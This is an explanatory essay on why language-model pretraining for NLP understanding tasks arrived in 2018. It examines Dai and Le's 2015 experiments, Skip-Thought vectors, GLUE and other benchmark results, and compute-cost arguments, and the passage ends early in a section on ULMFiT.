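# Why language model pretraining for understanding tasks arrived in 2018 rather than earlier

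## What changed in 2018

Language model pretraining builds text-processing software in two steps. Engineers first train a neural network to predict words in a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text. They then continue training it on a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable, using a much smaller set of hand-labelled examples. In 2018 this method overtook the specialised systems that researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) had designed for individual tasks. Today's large language models developed from this method.

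Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, then at Google, had described both steps of the method in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015). When OpenAI, an AI laboratory, announced its first GPT model in June 2018, it presented the work as building on theirs. Neural language models were fifteen years old by then. Possible explanations for the delay range from the price of computation to the habits of researchers.

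### One film-review classifier, built twice

A language model is a model trained to predict words of a text from the other words, usually the next word from those before it. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken in the light of what precedes it, a model that predicts next words well also has a probability for any sentence:

p(w1, w2, …, wT) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × … × p(wT | w1, …, wT−1)

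At each word in the training text, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then takes the actual next word from the text as the correct answer and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that word a little more probable.

Dai and Le used a public collection of film reviews to train a program that sorts them into favourable and unfavourable. It had 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and 25,000 for testing. At the time, such classifiers usually started from word vectors, which are lists of numbers, one list per word, computed from unlabelled text so that words with similar uses get similar lists. These vectors filled only the classifier's first layer. The NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder, in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, compared this to starting an image-recognition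 system with knowledge of edges but not shapes. Each word also had the same vector in every context, so "bank" had one vector for both its river and money senses. Every layer above the first started from random weights, so the classifier had to learn from the labelled reviews alone that "not" reverses a judgement and that praise for the actors may lead up to a complaint about the plot.

The second way is to pretrain all the layers of the network, which means training it on unlabelled text before training it on labelled examples of the target task. Ruder illustrates what a network can learn from this with the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". To predict the next word well, a model must learn that "but" signals a contrast, which also helps in classifying reviews. The engineer then replaces the part of the network that outputs the next word with a small part that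 outputs "favourable" or "unfavourable", and fine-tunes the network by continuing to train all or most of the pretrained weights on the labelled reviews. In Dai and Le's test, the classifier with word vectors got 10.0% of reviews wrong, and the best pretrained one got 7.2% wrong.

As an intermediate option, the engineer can keep the pretrained weights fixed, run each review through the network, and train a separate classifier from scratch on the outputs. Unlike word vectors, these outputs, called frozen features, take context into account, but someone still has to design the classifier.

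Dai and Le pretrained this classifier on film reviews, the same kind of text it had to classify. The 2018 systems instead used a general corpus, a large body of text not chosen to match the target task, such as Wikipedia or a collection of novels.

### The LSTM and the transformer

Dai and Le's network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers, and at each token learned gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new token enters and how much passes to the output. After the last token, the classifier uses the final contents of the memory. The reviews in the collection average 241 words, so a typical one takes at least 241 steps in order. A processor can handle several reviews at once, but within a review it cannot start on word 200 before finishing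 word 199. An opinion in the opening sentence also affects the result only if the memory retains it through all the later updates.

In each layer of the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017, every token attends directly to other tokens instead of relying on a memory carried along the text. The layer computes a weight for each of those tokens and blends their vectors in that proportion. GPT has twelve such layers, whether the text has ten tokens or five hundred. Each layer processes all positions in parallel. This works even for next-word prediction, because the whole training text is already known and the layer can block each position from attending to later ones. Jacob Devlin of Google, the lead author of BERT, names two practical advantages over the LSTM in his lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*: distant words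 have the same chance to matter as near ones, and the hardware can process a layer in one large multiplication.

### From 2003 to 2018

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published the first influential neural language model in 2003. Their network learned a vector for each word while learning to predict the next word. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, says the model's full impact came about a decade later because neural networks were so hard to train. Bengio's group used ordinary processors and lacked the software that now computes a network's weight adjustments automatically. In 2012, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh still complained that training took weeks on moderately sized data sets. Most working systems continued to rely on counts of short word sequences.

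In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston used a neural language model to help with various other language tasks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) point out in *BERT* that only the word vectors in such early work came from unlabelled text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a deliberately simple approximation to language modelling that produced good vectors quickly and with little computation. According to Ruder, the standard project in the following years used pretrained vectors in the first layer and a new network above them, which typically added two or three percentage points where labelled data were scarce. Dai and Le pretrained the layers above as well, in a paper released in November 2015. Ruder writes that it was still unclear afterwards whether a single pretrained language model could serve many tasks.

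Four systems appeared between January and October 2018. The first was ULMFiT, described in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018), which fine-tuned one LSTM design for six text classification data sets and cut error by 18–24% on most of them. In February, *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which added frozen features from forward and backward LSTM language models to existing systems and lowered their error by up to a fifth. In June, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced GPT, a transformer pretrained on about 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuned separately for each task. BERT, which appeared in October, was also a fine-tuned transformer, but it was pretrained to predict hidden words from the context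 on both sides.

### How large the change was

The best common measure is GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing data sets in April 2018. Each task involves judging a sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the task scores.

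Before GPT, the best score on the GLUE benchmark was 68.9. GPT scored 72.8 in June. BERT scored 80.4 in the paper Devlin and colleagues posted in October, and 80.5 in a later revision.

The system that scored 68.9 already used pretraining, since it was an LSTM with ELMo's frozen features, trained on all the tasks together. Wang and colleagues report in the final version of their paper, which uses a corrected form of one task, that an LSTM with only word vectors scored 63.9 and the best system with ELMo scored 70.0. The gain of about four points from 68.9 to 72.8 therefore measures the advantage of a fine-tuned transformer over frozen features in a custom-built network, not the value of pretraining itself.

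There is a stiffer comparison. The 68.9 belongs to one system doing everything, whereas a specialist only has to be good at one thing. Devlin and colleagues list the best result anyone had reached on each task before GPT, whatever the system. Five of the tasks, with the average over eight, look like this:

| Task | Labelled training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT (larger version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
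| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| SST-2: is a sentence from a film review favourable? | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| MRPC: do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| RTE: as MNLI, with far less data | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Average over eight tasks | | 74.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 |

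(The CoLA figures are correlations, on which guessing earns zero. The average leaves out the ninth task, WNLI, where every trained system had done worse than a program that always gives the commoner answer.)

Compared with the specialist systems taken together, GPT's lead shrinks to 1.2 points, and it scored below them on film reviews, MRPC and RTE. BERT led them by nearly eight points and did not score below them on any task. GLUE tends to favour pretraining, since Wang and colleagues included tasks with few labelled examples partly because they expected models trained separately on each task, with no outside knowledge, to fall behind on them. But BERT also led outside GLUE. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a described scene, it scored 86.3%, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier system, which used ELMo.

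### What needs explaining

"The arrival" here means the point when one pretrained model, fine-tuned with little change, beat task-specific systems across many understanding tasks. GPT narrowly met this definition in June 2018. Radford and colleagues report new best results on 9 of 12 data sets, and the only weights they added for each task were an output layer and the vectors for a few separator tokens. Anyone who finds GPT's margin too thin can date the arrival to October, when BERT met the definition with little doubt.

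ELMo and ULMFiT, two weaker advances from earlier that year, are easily confused with GPT. ELMo's better frozen features improved the purpose-built network for each task but did not replace it. ULMFiT improved text classification by fine-tuning a whole network, but it covered only that family of tasks, which Dai and Le had already worked on. The three advances may have faced different obstacles, so a change that might have produced ULMFiT in 2016 would not necessarily have produced GPT.

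Five explanations for the delay are in circulation:

1. Pretraining on a useful scale took more computation than laboratories would spend on an uncertain gain.
2. The LSTM could not turn pretraining to full account, and the method had to wait for the transformer.
3. Researchers lacked general corpora fit for pretraining, and benchmarks broad enough to show what a single model could do.
4. Nobody knew how to fine-tune a pretrained network reliably, without wiping out what it had learned.
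5. The people who could have done the work were occupied with other problems, and a feasible experiment went undone.

All five factors were scarcer in 2015 than in 2018, but that alone proves very little, since the same is true of many other things. A factor passes the stricter but-for test if pretraining would have arrived sooner had that factor alone been present earlier. The transformer, for instance, passes if a 2015 laboratory that had it, but otherwise had only the hardware, texts, fine-tuning methods and research interests of its day, would have produced something like GPT before June 2018. A factor that improved scores in 2018 can still fail the test if an adequate substitute existed in 2015.

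The test should cover combinations of factors as well as each factor alone. If two missing factors were both necessary, supplying only one would change nothing, so each would fail the test even though together they explain the whole delay.

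## What the 2015 pretraining experiments showed

Dai and Le pretrained a whole network on text close to the task and then fine-tuned it, using the hardware, data and techniques of 2015, so their results are the closest thing to a direct test of what was possible then. At the same conference, NIPS 2015, a group based in Toronto presented Skip-Thought vectors, the outputs of a network that it had pretrained on a general corpus of novels and then frozen. Neither group fine-tuned a network that had been pretrained on a general corpus.

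### Two objectives for one LSTM

Dai and Le pretrained their LSTM either to predict the next word or as a sequence autoencoder, a network trained to read a text into a vector and then reproduce the text. When the LSTM reaches the end of a review, its memory is its only record of the review. After an end marker, it has to output the review word by word from the beginning, receiving the previous word of the review at each step. It uses the same weights for reading and reproducing.

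The two objectives are closer than they sound, since removing the reading half of the autoencoder leaves a language model. If m stands for the memory after the first reading, the quantities that training tries to increase are:

Language model: log p(w1) + log p(w2 | w1) + … + log p(wT | w1, …, wT−1)

Autoencoder: log p(w1 | m) + log p(w2 | w1, m) + … + log p(wT | w1, …, wT−1, m)

An autoencoder must retain its whole input to reproduce it without mistakes, whereas a language model can discard anything that does not help predict the words that follow.

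Dai and Le copied the word vectors and all the LSTM's weights into the classifier, then fine-tuned it until the error on held-out examples began to rise. They told the conference's reviewers that copying only the word vectors, or only the LSTM weights, didn't work as well as copying both.

The LSTM's memory held 1,024 numbers, and each word vector had 512. An LSTM has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the new content, so the recurrent layer had about 4 × 1,024 × (512 + 1,024), or 6.3 million, weights. Pretraining ran for roughly 500,000 steps with 128 texts in each, or 64 million readings in total. The IMDB film-review collection described earlier has only 75,000 reviews outside the test set, so the network must have gone through them more than 800 times. To stop the classifier from memorising its few labelled examples, Dai and Le used dropout, which sets a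 random share of the numbers to zero during training. On IMDB they did this to 80% of the word-vector inputs.

### The test errors

Dai and Le report these error rates on four text datasets. All pretraining in the table used only the text that came with each dataset.

| Data set and task | Best earlier result they cite | No pretraining | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: long film reviews | 7.42 | 13.50 | 7.64 | 7.24 |
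| Rotten Tomatoes: one-sentence film reviews | 18.5 | 20.3 | 21.9 | 19.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups: which discussion group an email comes from | 17.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| DBpedia: Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories, read letter by letter | 1.74 | 13.64 | 1.50 | 2.34 |

Dai and Le report two different IMDB error rates for the language model, 7.64% in their table and 8.98% in the discussion below it, so the correct figure is uncertain. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the conference version. Both figures are lower than the 10.00% they got by starting the LSTM from word2vec vectors alone.

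The autoencoder beat the earlier record on IMDB by 45 reviews out of 25,000. That record was doubtful. It belonged to Paragraph Vectors, a method for turning documents into vectors that Le had devised with Tomas Mikolov. A year before Dai and Le's paper, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014) that they could reproduce the result only if they left the training and test data unshuffled, and they called it invalid. Their own run of the method got 11.3% of reviews wrong. Without the Paragraph Vectors result, the best earlier error rate was the 7.4% they reached by combining three models, which is practically the same as the doubtful record. Dai and Le therefore did set a record, narrowly, but another paper at the same conference beat it. Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang reached 6.51% in *Semi-supervised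 Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding* (2015). They trained small networks on the same unlabelled reviews to predict the words around each short stretch of text, froze them, and fed their outputs into a convolutional network, which examines short stretches at every position. Anyone comparing the two papers would have seen frozen features beat fine-tuning.

### A cure for unstable training

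Dai and Le emphasized stability most. Training corrects an LSTM by tracing each error back through the steps that led to it. Without pretraining, a network with 512 units could learn the IMDB task if errors were traced back only 400 words. With more units or more steps, training broke down, even when they carefully limited the size of the corrections. After pretraining with the autoencoder, changing the size of the network made little difference.

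The fall in error from 13.50% to 7.24% is hard to interpret because the pretrained network was also twice as large. Dai and Le told their peer reviewers that a network of only 256 units classified 90.5% of movie reviews correctly with pretraining, against 88.2% from random weights. That gain of 2.3 points is respectable but much smaller than the six-point one, which suggests that a good part of the improvement came from making a larger LSTM trainable at all. The 20 Newsgroups result suggests the same. The network pretrained on the same emails it would later classify, with no additional text, and its error still dropped by more than two points.

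If pretraining mainly helped the LSTM to train, other methods might also work. One did on DBpedia, where Dai and Le had the network predict the category after every letter, gave later predictions more weight, and reduced the error to 1.32% without pretraining. The same method failed on the newsgroup task, where the classifier got 71.6% wrong, so pretraining was at least more dependable.

In February 2016, Johnson and Zhang (2016) presented a more serious rival in *Supervised and Semi-Supervised Text Categorization using LSTM for Region Embeddings*. They removed the layer of word vectors, ran one LSTM forwards and another backwards, and classified each document from outputs collected along its whole length instead of from the final memory. Without pretraining, this network had an error rate of 8.14% on IMDB and 13.32% on 20 Newsgroups, where the rate for Dai and Le's best pretrained network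 had been 15.3%. Johnson and Zhang also tested Dai and Le's language-model pretraining on Reuters news stories, using 669,000 unlabelled articles. It lowered the LSTM's error rate in assigning topics from 16.04% to 14.65%, but a linear classifier using word counts, a technique from the 1990s, had an error rate of 10.76%.

By early 2016, it was reasonable to see pretraining as one of several ways to make an LSTM work on long documents, and not always the best one. ULMFiT later showed how much improvement was still possible when it cut the IMDB error to 4.6%, again with an LSTM.

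### The effect of more text

The Rotten Tomatoes experiments look better in hindsight. The dataset has only about 10,700 reviews, averaging 22 words each, so the pretrained networks overfitted badly. Dai and Le write in the preprint that the autoencoder first had an error of 20.3%, the same as without pretraining, and that further tuning lowered it to 19.3%. The error fell to 18.6% when they added the IMDB reviews to the pretraining text, and to 16.7% with 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon.

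The experiments included the right control, an LSTM that started from word2vec vectors trained on the same Amazon reviews, which got 21.7% wrong. The extra text therefore gave no improvement when used to pretrain only the first layer, but it cut the error by 3.6 points, compared with the LSTM without pretraining, when used to pretrain the recurrent layer as well. The test set had only about 1,070 reviews, so each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 points, and the smaller differences in this series could be chance. The five-point gap between the two uses of the Amazon text is less likely to be.

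Dai and Le concluded that unlabelled text could replace a good deal of expensive labelling. Another group had paid for labels on 215,154 phrases from these reviews, and only one of the seven systems trained with those labels beat their error rate of 16.7%. But all the text that helped in these experiments came from film reviews. Their only test of text from other sources used word vectors trained on Google News, which left the error at 20.5%.

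### Why language modelling looked weaker

The autoencoder did better than the language model on both film-review collections, and on Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining with the language model did worse than no pretraining. Dai and Le call the autoencoder slightly better in the introduction to the conference version. They suggest that language modelling is "a short-term objective", so the memory holds only what the network needs to predict the next few words.

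The suggestion made sense for their design. The classifier read the memory after the last word, the point at which an autoencoder must have the whole review stored. A language model near the end of a review, by contrast, can predict the next word with little information from the opening. Johnson and Zhang's classifier collected outputs from the whole text, so it would presumably have depended less on what the memory still held at the end.

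The results are weak evidence against language modelling in general, though. Language model pretraining beat the autoencoder by only about twenty emails on 20 Newsgroups, but by a clear margin on DBpedia. It also did better on a test with small photographs, which the network read one row of pixels at a time. A two-layer network got 26.0% wrong both without pretraining and with the autoencoder, and 18.7% wrong after learning to predict the next row. On IMDB the autoencoder was ahead by 100 reviews in 25,000, if the figure in the table is the correct one.

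Dai and Le gave the Amazon reviews only to the autoencoder, so the gap between its 16.7% error and the language model's 21.9% may reflect the extra text as well as the different objective. A follow-up that Dai co-wrote, *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), used language-model pretraining throughout and reported baseline errors of 7.39% on IMDB and, with the Amazon text, 17.9% on Rotten Tomatoes. The set-ups differ slightly, but these results leave little evidence that language-model pretraining was weaker, and they make 7.64% more believable than 8.98%.

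### Skip-Thought vectors

Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, wanted a single network that could turn any sentence into a vector useful for any task. They borrowed the idea behind word2vec, which learns about a word by predicting its neighbours, and applied it to sentences. In their example, three consecutive sentences are "I got back home", "I could see the cat on the steps" and "This was strange". An encoder reads the middle one into a vector h. Two decoders, each a language model that also receives h, then predict the sentences before and after it word by word. Training increases the sum

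log p(previous sentence | h) + log p(next sentence | h)

The networks were gated recurrent units, a simplified relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate memory cell. Kiros and colleagues trained them on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished books later used to train GPT. They counted 74 million sentences and 985 million words in it. They trained two encoders for about two weeks each, one reading forwards and one reading in both directions, and joined their outputs into a vector of 4,800 numbers. The encoders had a vocabulary of only 20,000 words, so the researchers used a linear mapping from word2vec to add vectors for about 900,000 more.

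For each task they froze the encoders and trained only a linear classifier on the vectors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of their eight tasks, next to the best results they list from word-count classifiers and from networks trained for the task.

| Task | Skip-Thought | Best word-count classifier | Best task-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: favourable? | 76.5 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
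| Product reviews: favourable? | 80.1 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| Subjective or objective? | 93.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Opinion phrases: positive? | 87.1 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| What type of question? | 92.2 | not listed | 93.6 |

The vectors came closest to the best systems at rating, from 1 to 5, how related two sentences are. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.858 with human judgements, compared with 0.841 for the best entry in the original competition and 0.868 for an LSTM that followed the grammatical structure of each sentence. On deciding whether two news sentences mean the same thing, the vectors scored 73.0%, against 77.4% for the best earlier system.

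In 2015, a single network pretrained on a general corpus gave adequate results on eight different tasks but the best results on hardly any of them. Kiros and colleagues concluded that for tasks such as judging sentiment, tuning a network on a small labelled set probably works better than using a generic sentence vector learned from far more text. Dai and Le's results are consistent with this. The 76.5% accuracy in the first row is for the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. That is an error of 23.5%, about three points worse than Dai and Le's LSTM without pretraining, although the two groups divided the reviews differently.

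The autoencoder did even worse under these conditions. Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, trained Dai and Le's autoencoder objective on the books, froze the network and classified the same film reviews. It got 62.6% right, while a classifier using weighted word counts got 73.7%. The autoencoder's success on film reviews in Dai and Le's experiments did not carry over to a network trained on novels and then frozen. Hill and colleagues did not include an ordinary next-word language model in their comparison. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), which came out three months after GPT, did include one. Forward and backward language models trained on a million sentences gave better frozen features than autoencoders or Skip-Thought encoders trained on up to 63 million. However, the tasks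 were labelling words with grammatical categories, which may suit a model trained to predict words.

### Experiments left undone

Neither project fine-tuned a network that had been pretrained on a general corpus, and NIPS reviewers noticed. One reviewer of *Skip-Thought Vectors* thought the only missing experiment was fine-tuning on a few of the data sets. The Toronto group did not take up the suggestion in its reply. A reviewer of Dai and Le's paper asked what would happen with pretraining on Wikipedia. They answered that they had pretrained on each task's own data, except in the tests that used reviews from outside it, and the published version has no Wikipedia experiment.

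Dai and Le also pretrained a new model for each data set. They showed that one method worked on several data sets, but pretraining's arrival in 2018 depended on the stronger finding that one pretrained model could work on several. All their published tasks involved labeling a single item. The submitted paper had included machine translation, but a reviewer found the gain of under 3% too preliminary, and Dai and Le offered to remove it. Google researchers returned to the problem a year later in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016).

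Neither paper tested reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a passage, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The second task already had a large data set, the Stanford corpus SNLI, released in 2015 with 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. In November 2015, *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* reported that Skip-Thought was 81.5% correct on SNLI, two points behind a network with an attention mechanism. That was a decent result for a pretrained encoder, but again not a reason to abandon task-specific design.

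Finally, no one tried a much larger network. Dai and Le used the same architecture for all their word-level tests, with the 6.3 million recurrent weights calculated above, while GPT's twelve layers have about 85 million. The Toronto group told NIPS's reviewers that results had improved with every increase in the size of the encoder's memory, and that they had stopped at 2,400 numbers because that was the most they could comfortably fit on their graphics processor. Two weeks of training at that size took them through the books roughly once.

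## The case that pretraining cost too much for too little gain

In lecture slides on BERT, Jacob Devlin gives an economic explanation for why the 2015 experiments did not lead directly to much larger ones. He says this kind of pretraining was unpopular until ELMo because good results took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as ordinary supervised training, with a model 10 to 100 times bigger trained for 100 to 1,000 times as many steps.

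He then imagines a researcher in 2013 whose well-tuned LSTM, with two layers of 512 units, classifies sentiment with 80% accuracy after eight hours of training. The researcher pretrains the same network as a language model for a week and gets 80.5%. The conference reviewers ask, "Who would do something so expensive for such a small gain?"

A week is only 21 times as long as eight hours, so the imaginary researcher has stopped far short of the scale at which, by Devlin's own estimate, pretraining becomes worthwhile. The argument therefore claims both that a useful run was expensive and that a small run gave no sign of what a large one would achieve. Devlin's explanation depends mostly on the second claim, because expense alone would not have put people off for long. Researchers in machine translation kept building larger models because they could see accuracy rise as they did so. A laboratory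 that sees no gain from the first few doublings of its spending has no reason to try another.

### What the large runs cost

Pretraining did take a lot of computation. Pretraining the larger BERT took four days on 16 Cloud TPUs, machines that Google builds for neural networks and rents out, for a total of 1,536 machine-hours. Devlin and colleagues say that fine-tuning for any result in their paper takes at most an hour on one of these machines. OpenAI pretrained GPT for a month on eight graphics processors, or about 5,760 processor-hours. If the LSTM in Devlin's story ran on one processor, GPT took 720 times as many processor-hours, which is near the bottom of his range.

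OpenAI called its eight-processor machine commodity hardware. Many laboratories could have used such a machine for a month in 2018, so the more interesting question is whether anyone before then had reason to do so.

### From 110 to 340 million parameters

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT in several sizes, using the same training procedure, and averaged five fine-tuning runs for each task. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9% with 3 layers to 84.4% with 12 layers (110 million parameters, or weights) and 86.6% with 24 layers (340 million). On MRPC, which has only about 3,600 labelled examples, it rose from 79.8% to 86.7% and then 87.8%. The last gain on MRPC is four or five sentence pairs in a development set of about 400, so on its own it could be chance. But the 24-layer model also scored higher than the 12-layer model on the test sets of other small tasks, with 70.1 against 66.4 on RTE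 and 60.5 against 52.1 on CoLA.

In earlier work, the benefit of enlarging pretrained networks had been less clear. Devlin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by the ELMo team, in which going from two layers to four gave mixed results, and a 2016 study by Oren Melamud and colleagues, in which 600 units worked better than 200 but 1,000 brought no further improvement. Both studies used frozen features. Devlin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the difference, because a fine-tuned model has very few new weights to learn from the labelled examples and can therefore use a large pretrained network even when examples are scarce. However, Skip-Thought's frozen features had improved with every increase in size.

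By 2018 people were willing to use a lot of compute for a small improvement. Doubling the smaller BERT's pretraining from 500,000 to a million steps added almost one point of accuracy on MNLI. The reviewers Devlin imagined rejected a trade-off not much worse than that, but BERT's extra point improved on a result that was already a record.

Devlin wrote in his slides that improvements from size had not levelled off. They have since levelled off for models of BERT's type. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained six such models with one recipe on up to two trillion tokens. The average GLUE score was 79.2 with 17 million parameters, 83.5 with 32 million, 87.2 with 68 million, 88.9 with 150 million, 90.8 with 400 million and 91.6 with a billion. *UltraBERT* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which stopped improving on such text tasks after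 a certain amount of pretraining.

*ModernELECTRA* (2026) points out that each doubling of model size at the bottom of Weller and colleagues' range adds about four points. This counts against the claim that small runs gave no hint of later gains. But the training text was about two thousand times as long as the book collection used for Skip-Thought. Weller and colleagues also did not train the same networks without pretraining, so their scores measure only how much size helps pretrained models.

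### Pretraining very small networks

In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained 24 compact versions of BERT with 4 million to 110 million parameters. They knew of no earlier systematic study of pretraining and fine-tuning at these sizes, and suspected that people had assumed a small network should save its limited capacity for the task itself.

Google's model card on Hugging Face gives GLUE scores for four small BERT models. The smallest, with 4.4 million parameters, scored 64.2, about the same as the 63.9 that Wang and colleagues got from an LSTM with word vectors. The second, with 11 million parameters, scored 65.8, and the third, with 29 million, scored 71.2, just above Wang and colleagues' best ELMo system. On CoLA, which tests grammar judgments, the two smallest models scored zero, no better than guessing, while the third scored 27.8. Anyone who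 had tried a very small pretrained transformer on this task would have seen no sign that a larger one could do it.

These scores do not separate the effects of pretraining and architecture. Two other groups each trained the same small networks with and without pretraining. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) used a simplified English limited to 21,000 words that occur in speech to children, and kept only the GLUE examples that fit this vocabulary. In *EmbBERT*, Bravin, Pavan and colleagues (2025) built networks that run in two megabytes of memory and pretrained them with one pass through the book collection used for GPT.

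| Network | Parameters | GLUE without pretraining | GLUE with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues: one narrow layer | 1.25 million | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deshpande and colleagues: eight layers, short word vectors | 11.9 million | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Deshpande and colleagues: four layers | 13.1 million | 47.2 | 60.7 |
| Deshpande and colleagues: eight layers | 16.2 million | 40.2 | 56.3 |
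| Bravin and colleagues: shrunken BERT | 0.29 million | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| Bravin and colleagues: redesigned network | 0.36 million | 57.1 | 63.5 |

(The two groups tested on different versions of GLUE, so their scores are not comparable with each other.)

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps networks with as few as 1.25 million parameters. Their figures hardly support this, since one network of that size gained 0.2 points and another lost 1.5. At around 12 or 13 million parameters, the effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of 13.5 points, depending on the network's shape. The largest gains arose partly because the deeper networks trained badly from random weights, as was also the case for Dai and Le. Comparing the best pretrained network with the best unpretrained one is fairer and gives a gain of 8.6 points. Each run took less than a day on a single consumer graphics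 processor, so this was a large gain for little money.

But the simplified English accounts for much of the gain. When Deshpande and colleagues pretrained the four-layer network on ordinary text for the same number of steps, it scored about 48.6, a fifth lower than with simplified English. That is barely above the 47.2 it scored without pretraining, though the comparison is rough because the unpretrained version used the smaller vocabulary. The two-layer network scored about three points below its unpretrained version.

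Bravin and colleagues happened to run an experiment much like the one Devlin imagined. On the IMDB film reviews, pretraining raised their shrunken BERT's score from 79.0% to 79.4%. Their redesigned network reached 84.10% with pretraining, but a much simpler one, with word vectors and a single convolution, reached 84.08% without it. Pretraining raised the redesigned network's GLUE score by 6.5 points, but nearly four of those points came from one task, rating how similar two sentences are.

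The amount of pretraining text matters as well as the size of the network. Gross, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny language models*, pretrained a six-layer BERT on different amounts of Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it to sort news stories into four topics, with 1,000 labelled stories for each. Accuracy was 84.0% without pretraining, 85.4% with 2,000 paragraphs, 89.1% with 90,000 and 93.5% with about six million. Pretraining also helped less when more labelled examples were available. On the DBpedia abstracts, it added 5.3 points with 100 labelled examples per category and less than one point with 40,000.

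Other methods could match the improvement from a small amount of pretraining with fewer resources. Gross and colleagues classified the news stories by a vote of three one-layer networks, without pretraining, and got 86.8% right. The six-layer network pretrained on 5,000 paragraphs got 86.1%.

So the gain from pretraining shrinks with less text and fewer weights, and for ordinary designs it disappears at around a million parameters. With ordinary English and a short training run, it can be close to zero even at around 10 million. Devlin's hypothetical LSTM would have about 4 million recurrent weights, so his half-point gain is a realistic guess for a network pretrained on a general corpus. But all these experiments used transformers or close relatives, and small LSTMs may behave differently.

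Dai and Le's LSTMs did better than the one Devlin imagines. Even a small one gained more than two points on IMDB, which hinted that pretraining could help, although it was pretrained on film reviews and other methods did as well. The reviewers in 2015 also behaved differently from those Devlin imagines, since they raised further pretraining experiments with both groups. But their reviews are limited evidence, because both papers were accepted, and a project abandoned after a disappointing week would have left no reviews.

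### Why a small network might gain so little

In his later slides, Devlin suggests that a pretrained model must be much bigger than a particular task requires because it has to learn millions of features of language to predict words well. Fine-tuning then picks out the few that the task needs.

Turc and colleagues' work on distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, fits this idea. They pretrained a network of 11 million parameters, then trained it on a 340-million-parameter BERT's sentiment predictions for millions of Amazon book reviews. It became as accurate as the large model. A small network can evidently classify sentiment very well, but it may be too small to learn everything else about language in the process.

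However, some of the expense came from inefficient methods. *ELECTRA* (2020) describes a small transformer, trained on a single graphics processor, that scored higher on GLUE than GPT. The small model learned to spot words that another network had replaced, instead of predicting missing ones. A cheap and convincing demonstration was therefore possible in principle, but this one depended on the transformer and on two more years of pretraining research.

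### One laboratory pays, and everyone fine-tunes

Devlin's reviewers charge the whole week of pretraining to a single task. If many tasks can share the same pretrained weights, the sum changes:

cost per task = (cost of pretraining ÷ number of tasks) + cost of fine-tuning

Using the larger BERT for only one task would take about 1,537 machine-hours. Sharing the pretraining across the 11 tasks in the paper reduces this to about 141 hours per task, and sharing it across a thousand tasks reduces it to about two and a half. Someone who downloads the pretrained weights needs only to fine-tune them, which takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

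When OpenAI announced GPT, it listed the month of pretraining as a drawback, but added that the work "only has to be done once" and that it was releasing the model so that others would not have to repeat it. Devlin attributes BERT's success partly to its release, because the code needed little other software, was well documented and came with ready-to-run examples. Google later also released Turc and colleagues' compact models, which *Smaller BERT Models* (2020) describes as intended for places with limited computing resources. Weller and colleagues report that people and programs downloaded the smaller BERT 90 million times in March 2025.

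Sharing pretrained models explains the method's rapid spread after 2018 better than it explains the delay. Researchers had been downloading ready-made word vectors since 2013, but they had no whole network worth sharing. Dai and Le pretrained a new network for each data set, so the cost could not be spread across several uses. The first laboratory to build a general model still had to pay for all the training before it knew whether anyone would want the result.

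### ULMFiT as a counterexample

ULMFiT is the main evidence against Devlin's account. It made large improvements with a modest-sized LSTM pretrained on Wikipedia, so such gains didn't require a transformer or pretraining on BERT's scale.

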